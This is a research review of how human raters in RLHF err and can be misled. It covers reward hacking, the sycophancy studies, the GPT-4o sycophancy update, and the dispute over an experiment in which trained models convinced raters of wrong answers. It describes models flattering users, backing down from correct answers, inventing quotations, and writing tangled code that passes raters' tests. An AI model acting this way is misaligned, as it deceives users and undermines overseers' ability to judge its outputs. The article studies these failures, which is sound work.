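# Evidence that human raters make mistakes and can be misled by AI models

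## How human ratings train AI models, and where raters go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models to produce outputs that people rate highly. Researchers call the people who give the ratings raters, annotators or evaluators. Developers use RLHF because many goals are easier to recognise than to write down as a formula.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example, in which human ratings taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. A rater watched two short video clips of the robot moving and picked the one that came closer to a backflip. The robot learned the move from about 900 of these choices, which took the rater less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for a good backflip, but the robot trained on it flipped less elegantly. Chatbot raters do much the same job, except that they read two replies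 and pick the better one.

### The three steps of RLHF

Christiano and colleagues set out the modern form of training AI models with human feedback in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps.

First, the model produces outputs and raters compare them, usually two at a time.

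Next, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model gives each output a score, r. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If raters pick A 70% of the time, training pushes the gap towards ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If they split evenly, it pushes the gap towards zero.

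Finally, developers train the original model by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model replaces the raters at this stage because people could not rate outputs fast enough. The backflipping robot, for example, practiced for about 70 hours in simulation. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and they may repeat the cycle with new ratings as the model changes.

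### True quality, the human rating and the predicted rating

Each output has a true quality, which is how good it actually is, a human rating, and a predicted rating, which is the reward model's estimate of how raters would rate it. For a factual question, true quality depends on whether the output matches the ground truth, a correct label set independently of the rater. The last training step uses only the predicted rating.

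An invented example shows how a reward model can predict ratings perfectly and still train a chatbot to give false answers. Suppose a user gives a chatbot a long news article about a fire and asks what caused it, but the article doesn't give the cause. In answer A, the chatbot says so. In answer B, it blames a faulty heater that the article never mentions. For simplicity, suppose raters approve or reject each answer separately. Most of them skim the article, so 60% approve A and 80% approve B, and the reward model predicts both figures perfectly. The chatbot gives each answer half the time before training, but gives B 90% of the time afterward.

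| Average over the chatbot's answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True quality (share correct) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Human rating (share of raters approving) | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Predicted rating | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Training has worked exactly as designed, and the chatbot is now wrong 90% of the time.

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It can also come from errors in the reward model. Casper and colleagues note that language models trained without the penalty described above often drift into nonsensical text that the reward model scores highly. New human ratings would quickly expose that failure, because raters dislike nonsense, but not the one in the fire example, where the raters themselves prefer the wrong answer. Developers usually test a reward model by training a model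 on it and asking people to rate the results. Casper and colleagues point out that failures in training and testing will therefore tend to coincide.

### Which rater problems can developers fix?

Casper and colleagues list ten problems with human feedback and label each one either tractable or fundamental. A problem is tractable if developers could reasonably address it by improving RLHF, and fundamental if it is so serious that overcoming it would take a method that no longer counts as RLHF.

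Several of the ten problems concern who the raters are and how developers collect the data. The raters may not represent the population, some hold harmful opinions, and a malicious rater could plant a hidden trigger in the model by rewarding bad behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears. The survey classifies all of these as tractable. It classifies two trade-offs as fundamental, one between the cost and the quality of ratings, and the other between how much information a rating contains and how quickly a person can give it. Pairwise choices are quick, but they do not record how much better one option is. Suppose option A is always worth 1. Option B is worth 10, but raters recognise this only 40% of the time and otherwise judge it worthless. They will prefer A in most comparisons, even though the value they recognise in B averages 4.

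The remaining four problems most directly affect whether raters judge correctly. The survey labels two of them tractable: haste or inattention, and missing information. It labels the other two fundamental: some tasks are too hard for people to judge, and people can be misled.

The simplest mistakes come from rushing. Developers often pay raters per item, which rewards speed over care, and some people doing this kind of work now have chatbots do it for them. Better working conditions and quality checks would help. Casper and colleagues concede that such mistakes will never disappear entirely, and they call their distinction between tractable and fundamental problems "soft".

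Casper and colleagues illustrate missing information with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Raters saw the scene through a single camera, and the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The experimenters fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which let raters judge depth. (Casper and colleagues credit the experiment to a 2020 DeepMind post, but that post retells work that OpenAI had described in 2017.)

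The fix supports the label "tractable", but the case also fits the description of a fundamental problem, since the raters were misled and the robot's training exploited their mistake. The white lines worked because the researchers could see the failure and knew which piece of information was missing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) mathematically studies how RLHF can go wrong when raters see only part of what happened, and calls one such failure "deceptive inflation". Casper and colleagues suggest giving raters everything the model can observe, but admit that it may be hard to present this in a form people can follow. If a model has read thousands of pages, giving the rater all of them supplies the missing information but makes the rating task difficult.

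Casper and colleagues' main example of a task that is too hard for raters comes from OpenAI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave raters unlimited time to find flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. Casper and colleagues report that the raters missed over half of the critical errors in summaries written by models, but the closest figure in the experiment is for summaries that people had written to mislead. The writers put a hard-to-spot flaw in each summary and recorded what it was. Raters found that flaw only 27% of the time.

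The model-written summaries had no such record, so it is impossible to calculate how many errors raters missed in them. Raters criticised 54% of these summaries when working alone and 78% when they could read criticisms written by an AI model. This suggests that raters working alone overlooked real flaws, although Saunders and colleagues say that some of the criticisms raters made with AI help were nit-picking.

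This experiment may not show a fundamental problem. Saunders and colleagues say that the task is not very hard for people, who need at most about ten minutes. They also told raters to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so some raters may have missed flaws because they skipped the relevant part. Those errors would be closer to inattention. Raters also did better when they were shown AI-written criticisms, finding 45% of the planted flaws. Raters with an AI assistant still give human feedback, and the rest of RLHF can stay the same, so at least part of this problem looks tractable by the survey's own definition. Even with this help, however, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws in a task described as not very hard.

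The distinction between tractable and fundamental problems is therefore only approximate. Raters might make mistakes because they rush, lack information or find the task difficult, and developers can reduce each of these causes to some extent. Being misled is a different kind of problem, because training can teach a model to exploit mistakes from any of these causes. The best argument for calling it fundamental is that some mistakes will always remain, and training rewards a model for finding them.

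### Inconsistency, bias and exploited bias

The harm from raters' mistakes depends on whether the mistakes are random or lean in one direction, and on whether the model being trained has learned to exploit them. Discussions of RLHF often don't distinguish between these cases.

Random inconsistency is the easiest problem to deal with, because it tends to average out. If five raters each have a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which raters agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. This level of disagreement means that developers need more ratings per item, but it does not show that the average rating is wrong.

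Adding raters doesn't correct a bias that they share. If most people prefer a confident or agreeable answer to a correct one, a larger panel will only make the wrong verdict look more certain, and the reward model will learn that preference like any other pattern. Casper and colleagues mention such a case, in which raters choosing text that met certain constraints came to favour evasive answers with little substance.

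A rater bias does more harm once a model has learned to exploit it. In the fire example, raters approved the invented cause 80% of the time both before and after training, but the chatbot went from giving it in half of its answers to giving it in nine out of ten. An error rate measured on a model's outputs before training can therefore badly understate the error rate afterwards. The robot hand is a real case, but researchers disagree about how readily ordinary RLHF produces the same effect in language models.

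*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two existing sets of human ratings for inconsistency. In one, PRISM, people scored chatbot replies out of 100. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three separate occasions. The other set comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs of these prompts made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores for such a pair differed by more than 30 points.

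Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but the correct figure seems to be about 11%. They simulated panels of five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% figure seems to add the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%, but only the 17 changes come from removing inconsistent raters. The prompts also make flips more likely than usual, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline cases on which people would disagree.

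The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so including the other half makes the overall ratings more lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a sign that inconsistent labels are biased as well as noisy. But their measure allows another explanation. It counts raters as inconsistent if their scores vary widely among prompts on the same theme, relative to how much their scores vary overall. Li and colleagues designed the prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater who separates mild requests from serious ones within a theme could look inconsistent. These data also can't show which half of the raters was closer to right, because there is no ground truth for how harmful a borderline prompt is. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

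### What human ratings still do

Developers no longer rely on human ratings alone. An AI judge, a model that rates another model's outputs, can replace the human rater, and on some tasks a program can check the answer, for instance by running tests on code. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human feedback may become less important as a result, but maintain that training on preferences is still central to safety, personalisation and evaluation. They offer no measurements of how much developers use it. In one example of evaluation, Li and colleagues used their 15,000 human ratings to test how well AI safety models predict people's judgements of harm. AI judges also depend on human ratings, because researchers commonly validate a judge by checking how often it agrees with people. If people are unreliable on a given kind of question, high agreement is weak evidence that the judge is right.

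## Experiments on confident and agreeable answers

In 2023, two groups of researchers tested whether raters share a bias toward confident answers or toward answers that agree with the user.

### Confident answers

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first estimated how much different types of error lower a text's overall score. They collected 900 texts, mostly written by four language models, in response to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers (paid raters recruited online) checked each text for ten types of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A separate group scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important.

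Refusals lowered ratings the most. Factual errors lowered them much less, as did misreporting something in the request, such as the article to be summarised. The estimate may understate how much raters care about facts, because it uses only the errors that the first group noticed, and those raters agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Unreliable labels make an error's effect on ratings look smaller than it is. Whether raters overlook factual errors or care little about them hardly matters for training, because a model isn't penalised for a factual error that raters overlook.

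In a second experiment, the researchers gave models instructions that raters could not see. One instruction was to write like a persuasive authority, and another was to write cautiously, as if the model did not know the topic. Since the instructions might change how many mistakes the models actually made, the researchers checked 300 answers themselves. The table leaves out answers that raters marked as refusals.

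| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Answers with a factual error, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| More assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Less assertive | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in assertive answers and the most in cautious ones, while the authors found the opposite. Crowdworkers reported errors at about a fifth of the authors' rate in ordinary answers and less than a tenth in assertive ones.

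These figures come from small samples. The 300 checks covered five conditions, including two that varied how complex the language was, so each condition had about 60 answers. The percentages correspond to roughly 12 errors in the ordinary answers, 14 in the assertive ones and 6 in the cautious ones. That is weak evidence that the assertive answers contained more errors, but fairly strong evidence that crowdworkers missed most of the errors. The experts were the authors themselves, who acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

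Crowdworkers probably missed some errors because they worked quickly. The instructions told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but Hosking and colleagues paid 60p for each pair of answers and median pay came to over £13 an hour, so the typical rater spent under three minutes checking two answers for seven types of error. The scoring rule may also have hidden errors that some raters noticed. The researchers took the majority verdict of about four raters and counted a tie as half an error. If each rater independently noticed 30% of the errors, this rule would record only about 22% of them, because it would discard errors that only a minority of raters spotted.

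A third group of raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality scores. This does not show that assertiveness caused the higher scores, because a good answer is usually more persuasive. The hidden instructions are better evidence of cause, since the assertive one raised quality scores slightly and the cautious one produced the lowest scores. However, the cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters dislike refusals.

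Hosking and colleagues also offer what they call preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same quality score. But the two models also differ in size, developer and training data, and two of the three authors worked at Cohere. Comparing one model before and after RLHF would be a better test.

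### Agreeable answers

Sycophancy means telling users what they believe or want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for signs of it in 15,000 pairs of answers that Anthropic's raters had already compared. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which answer had more of each of 23 features, such as being truthful, sounding authoritative or matching the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the raters' choices:

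P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight raters give the feature. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in data not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same ratings.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters chose, although sounding authoritative sometimes mattered more. Being truthful also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so raters would choose the more agreeable of two otherwise similar answers at most about 56 times in 100. An agreeable but false answer can easily lose to a true one that is also clearer and better supported.

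A small preference can still have a large effect once developers train a model on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of RLHF, in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here r is the reward model's score for the answer, and β is how strongly training favours high scores. Winning 56% of comparisons corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time, the agreeing and correcting answers differ in no other way, and β is 10. Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^2.4, or about 11, so the model then agrees about 92% of the time. In practice, other features also affect the score, and truthfulness can outweigh agreement.

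Sharma and colleagues next compared sycophantic answers with truthful ones, using 266 common misconceptions. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a simple correction 95% of the time. Because the simple corrections gave no details, the scores may have reflected a preference for fuller answers as much as for agreeable ones. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than sycophantic answers, but on the hardest of eight difficulty levels the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

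Crowdworkers then compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections, and five people judged each pair. They usually preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The researchers deliberately made this test difficult. Raters could not look anything up, and each sycophantic answer was the one that another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. An ordinary chatbot's agreeable answers would probably be less persuasive. The raters were also not the users who had stated the misconceptions, so they had less reason to enjoy the agreement, though some may have shared the misconceptions. The experiment therefore measures how well people detect a persuasive falsehood, and provides little evidence about whether they reward a chatbot for agreeing with them.

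Doubtful labels could explain some of the drop in raters' accuracy at the harder difficulty levels. Sharma and colleagues ranked the misconceptions by Claude 2's estimate of how likely each was to be true, so the hardest level contains the claims that are least obviously false. One is that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking, and a rater who accepted it would not clearly be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that some of their misconceptions may be true.

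### How much sycophancy comes from raters?

Sharma and colleagues also tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five were sycophantic. The assistants praised a text more when users said they liked it and moved their answers towards a user's guess. They often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, even though they could name the poet when asked. They backed down when a user questioned a correct answer, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

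All five assistants had learned from human feedback, but that alone doesn't show that the feedback made them sycophantic. To test this, the researchers measured sycophancy while optimising answers against Claude 2's reward model. When they generated up to 32 answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the answers followed users' guesses less and repeated fewer of users' mistakes about poems. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model began to repeat more of these mistakes, and its feedback on texts became more biased. The model was already sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

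Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their analysis, light optimisation makes a model more sycophantic only if the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones. They tested this on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

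*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training to find when sycophancy first appears. The earliest were base models, which have only learned to predict text. The next had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and later ones had also learned from preferences between answers.

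The researchers first put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question. Every base model shifted towards the claimed answer, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. RLHF cannot have caused this, because base models have not been through it. Some of the shift may not be deference, because mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half as much effect as the professor's claim.

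The tendency to abandon a correct answer when challenged had a different origin. After a model had answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that the researchers could test this way mostly kept their answers. Every later version gave way more often than its base model, including those that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced the problem in the Tülu 3 family, but in the OLMo 2 family the problem got worse at each stage of training.

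Yao and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they counted changed answers. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim moves it by more than it originally favoured that answer. Suppose one model favours the right answer by 1 unit and a claim moves it by 2, while another favours it by 5 and the claim moves it by 3. Only the first changes its answer, although the claim moved the second further. Later training made models favour their original answers much more strongly, so they could look less sycophantic without giving the user's claim any less weight.

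These results make it hard to blame raters for all sycophancy. Ratings might still contribute indirectly through supervised fine-tuning, if the example answers came from older models trained on ratings. The main tests used small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and looked only at the letter each model chose. Models that reason before answering may behave differently.

### How people perceive agreement

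Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, object that research on sycophancy rarely measures how people perceive it, and none of the studies they reviewed did so directly. They recommend a term such as "agreeableness bias" for results that do not measure human perception. The objection applies to Yao and colleagues, who used no human participants. Sharma and colleagues asked people which answers they preferred, but not whether the agreeable ones seemed flattering. Whether people notice flattery also matters for explaining what causes sycophancy, because those who notice it may rate the answer lower.

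In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of a chatbot. People rated the version told to put accuracy before agreement at 3.66 out of 5 for respectfulness, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. They also found it less satisfying than the other three versions and trusted it less than the ordinary one. But they rated the two versions told to be sycophantic no higher than the ordinary version, which was already quite agreeable. The researchers could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the chatbot expressed it.

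People may want only a limited amount of agreement. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) found that trust rose and then fell as answers became more validating. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) links positive impressions to an excited tone but not to obsequiousness. Still, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people said they were 13% more likely to use a sycophantic model again.

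Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings will favour agreement more when people rate answers to their own prompts, since they may hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. This would apply to users who judge replies to their own messages, but not to paid raters who judge replies to someone else. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this conjecture.

### The GPT-4o update

User feedback contributed to the best-known case of sycophancy in a released product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was clearly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

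In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

The case is therefore evidence about user feedback more than about paid raters. OpenAI does not say how much of the main reward signal came from paid raters, so their ratings may have helped to restrain sycophancy. The company calls its explanation an early assessment. It reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

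User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, though none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking a release over concerns like the testers', even when user trials look good.

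## The experiment in which training made wrong answers more convincing, and the dispute over it

Studies of confident and agreeable answers show what raters like, but not whether training on ratings makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly. People judged answers from a model before and after RLHF, and they accepted wrong answers more often from the model after RLHF. Wen and colleagues presented the work in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Later that year, three other researchers argued that faults in the training code could explain much of the result.

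Wen and colleagues call the effect "U-Sophistry", short for unintended sophistry, meaning that a model gets better at convincing people of wrong answers even though no one intended it to. Earlier researchers had mostly made models misleading on purpose. Wen and colleagues say that even Sharma and colleagues, in their human study, prompted the model to deceive.

### Two tasks with known answers

The first task was to answer reading questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a test of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average nearly 4,000 words. The answer counted as correct is the majority choice of the question's writer and several people who read the whole passage with no time limit. When three new readers answered each question without a time limit, their majority choice was right 93.5% of the time. On about half of the questions, most people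 who had only 45 seconds chose a wrong answer.

Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong answer. The model had to pick one and write an argument for it.

The second task was programming. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 problems and checked solutions by running them on test cases. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

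### Three training rewards

Wen and colleagues used Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each with 7 billion parameters. They first trained both models to imitate example answers, then used reinforcement learning with one of three rewards.

For reading, the researchers used two reward models. The one they call task-specific was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments about QuALITY passages. The one they call general was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two models' replies.

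For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated raters with a simple rule. Raters in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, and the rule therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

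### What the raters accepted

Wen and colleagues recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. They had already dropped 10 reading recruits for low accuracy, especially those who agreed blindly with the model, so the remaining raters were probably more careful than average. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

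The reading raters could consult the passage but had only three minutes per question. Reading the whole passage at 250 words a minute would take about 16 minutes, so they had to skim or search. The programming raters had ten minutes and could run each program on their own tests. Raters reported their confidence that an output was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval.

| Setup | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
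|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups.

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues report in their abstract that it rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these figures are percentage points. Relative to its starting value, each rate rose by about 60%.

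The rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each setup. Otherwise the rate might have changed just because the model had begun to fail on different questions. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a rise of 18 or 24 points.

Suppose raters in the programming setup judge 1,000 programs from the model before training and 1,000 from after. They misjudge 313 of the first set and 457 of the second, which is 144 more, and they approve 143 more. If both sets contain the same number of correct programs, each extra approval of a correct program removes a mistake and each extra approval of a wrong program adds one. Mistakes could therefore rise by about as much as approvals only if almost all the extra approvals went to wrong programs.

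The same calculation for the task-specific reading reward gives about 108 more approvals of wrong answers per 1,000 and 48 fewer approvals of right ones. Raters in that setup were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

### How the wrong answers convinced people

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing, while the original's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. On one question about funding for open-access journals, the trained version supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic figures, and the rater agreed, citing those figures. The trained version also argued more consistently than the original, which sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, and so alerted raters that something was wrong.

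In programming, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters struggled to follow them and relied on running tests, but the programs often passed every test a rater wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. Yet it passed all of the rater's tests, while the original model's program failed the first one.

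Wen and colleagues measured the code's complexity across many programs but illustrated the other tactics with selected examples, so it is unclear how much each tactic contributed to the rise in false positives.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe did little better than guessing on their model, although a similar one had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

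### Checks on the result

The programming raters spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training than on those it wrote before (558 seconds against 540), and they wrote slightly more tests, so they did not do worse because they tried less hard. The evidence is weaker for the reading raters. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, so the time limit would have hidden any difference in how long they were willing to spend.

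Error rates rose for most raters (71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming), so a few gullible raters do not explain the result. However, there were only ten programming raters, and the statistical evidence that their error rates rose is borderline (p = 0.049).

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, and not reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong answers convincing. The comparison is harder to interpret for the reading questions, because the control rewarded only the choice of answer. Training therefore did not encourage the model to improve its arguments, and raters often said they were unsure.

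### The critique

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and reran part of the training. They posted their critique on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2025, and a version later appeared at ICLR 2026. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how much ordinary RLHF has that effect. Their doubt rests on two serious faults they found in the reading task.

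One fault was that the reward models never saw the story. They received only the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument. They could not check whether a quotation was real, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

The other problem was that the model in training received only the beginning of each story, because the code cut stories to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that about 86–88% did not. In most cases, the model in training could only guess and then invent support for its guess. When the critics reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

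According to the critics, Wen and colleagues' paper mentions neither the missing story nor the shortening. A table in its appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the story, but it also leaves the story out of the trained model's inputs, even though that model saw part of it. A reader therefore could not have discovered the problem from the table.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

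Next they reintroduced both faults, the missing stories and the shortened ones, but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the new prompts must have mattered too. This test therefore does not support the critics' claim, in their summary, that the two faults entirely caused the reward hacking. The new prompts also describe a system that marks which quotations really appear in the story. That would help a reward model discount invented evidence, which was one of the original model's main tactics.

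The critics also define reward hacking narrowly, counting it only when the reward rises and accuracy falls. This definition would exclude Wen and colleagues' main finding, that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same.

Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment. They found that its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

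### The reply

In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen's side maintains that flawed supervision was part of the design. They call the trained model a "model organism", meaning a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw so that they can study it. The researchers did not instruct the model to deceive anyone or reward deception directly. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. They also say that truncation is common in popular training software, but concede that leading AI companies may have enough computing power to avoid it.

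The argument about rushed raters is partly convincing. Even before training, people with three minutes and the full passage were wrong more than 40% of the time, so they were not much more accurate than a judge that had to guess. But unlike a reward model without the story, a rushed person can still look up a suspicious quotation. The reply cites earlier experiments in which judges could not read the whole story, but Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

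The reply is weaker on the shortened stories. Even perfect raters could not have taught the model to find answers in text it never saw, so hiding most of the story from it in training is not flawed supervision. Rewarding correct answers in the control run did raise the model's accuracy, so it could apparently still learn something. But the claim in the original paper was that the effect "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices", and a model that usually lacks the text it needs is a poor test of that claim.

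### What remains of the finding

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups, changed several things at once and ran no human study. Their critique casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would produce a model like the one in the original experiment. It does not change the finding that people accepted many more wrong answers from the trained model, even though they had the passage in front of them and a financial incentive to be right.

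The critique weakens the programming result least, but the training in that experiment was also the least like ordinary RLHF. The reward came from two easy tests that the researchers chose, rather than from a reward model trained on human ratings. The result is good evidence that a model can learn to exploit the kind of shallow check that people make, but it provides less evidence about what models learn from a typical reward model.

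No one seems to have repeated the human study, and the closest later experiment used an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model deciding which answers to reward. In the basic version of this training, accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined while the reward kept rising. The judge also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

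In this experiment, the judge saw the full question and solution, and the model in training had the whole problem, so reward hacking does not require the faults that Chandna and colleagues found. It can happen just because the judge is weaker than the model. But an AI judge may have weaknesses that people do not share, so the experiment cannot show that human raters would have accepted the same wrong solutions.

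*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating. On the Marketplace benchmark, the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. The study measured how misleading the answers were, not whether raters could spot the errors in them.

### Older models and newer persuaders

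Wen and colleagues' models are now old and very small, and newer models make far fewer mistakes on this reading task. GPT-4o, which is no longer recent, answered 92–95% of the critics' sample correctly when it had the full stories. Raters would therefore see fewer wrong answers from a current model, but the remaining ones might be harder to catch.

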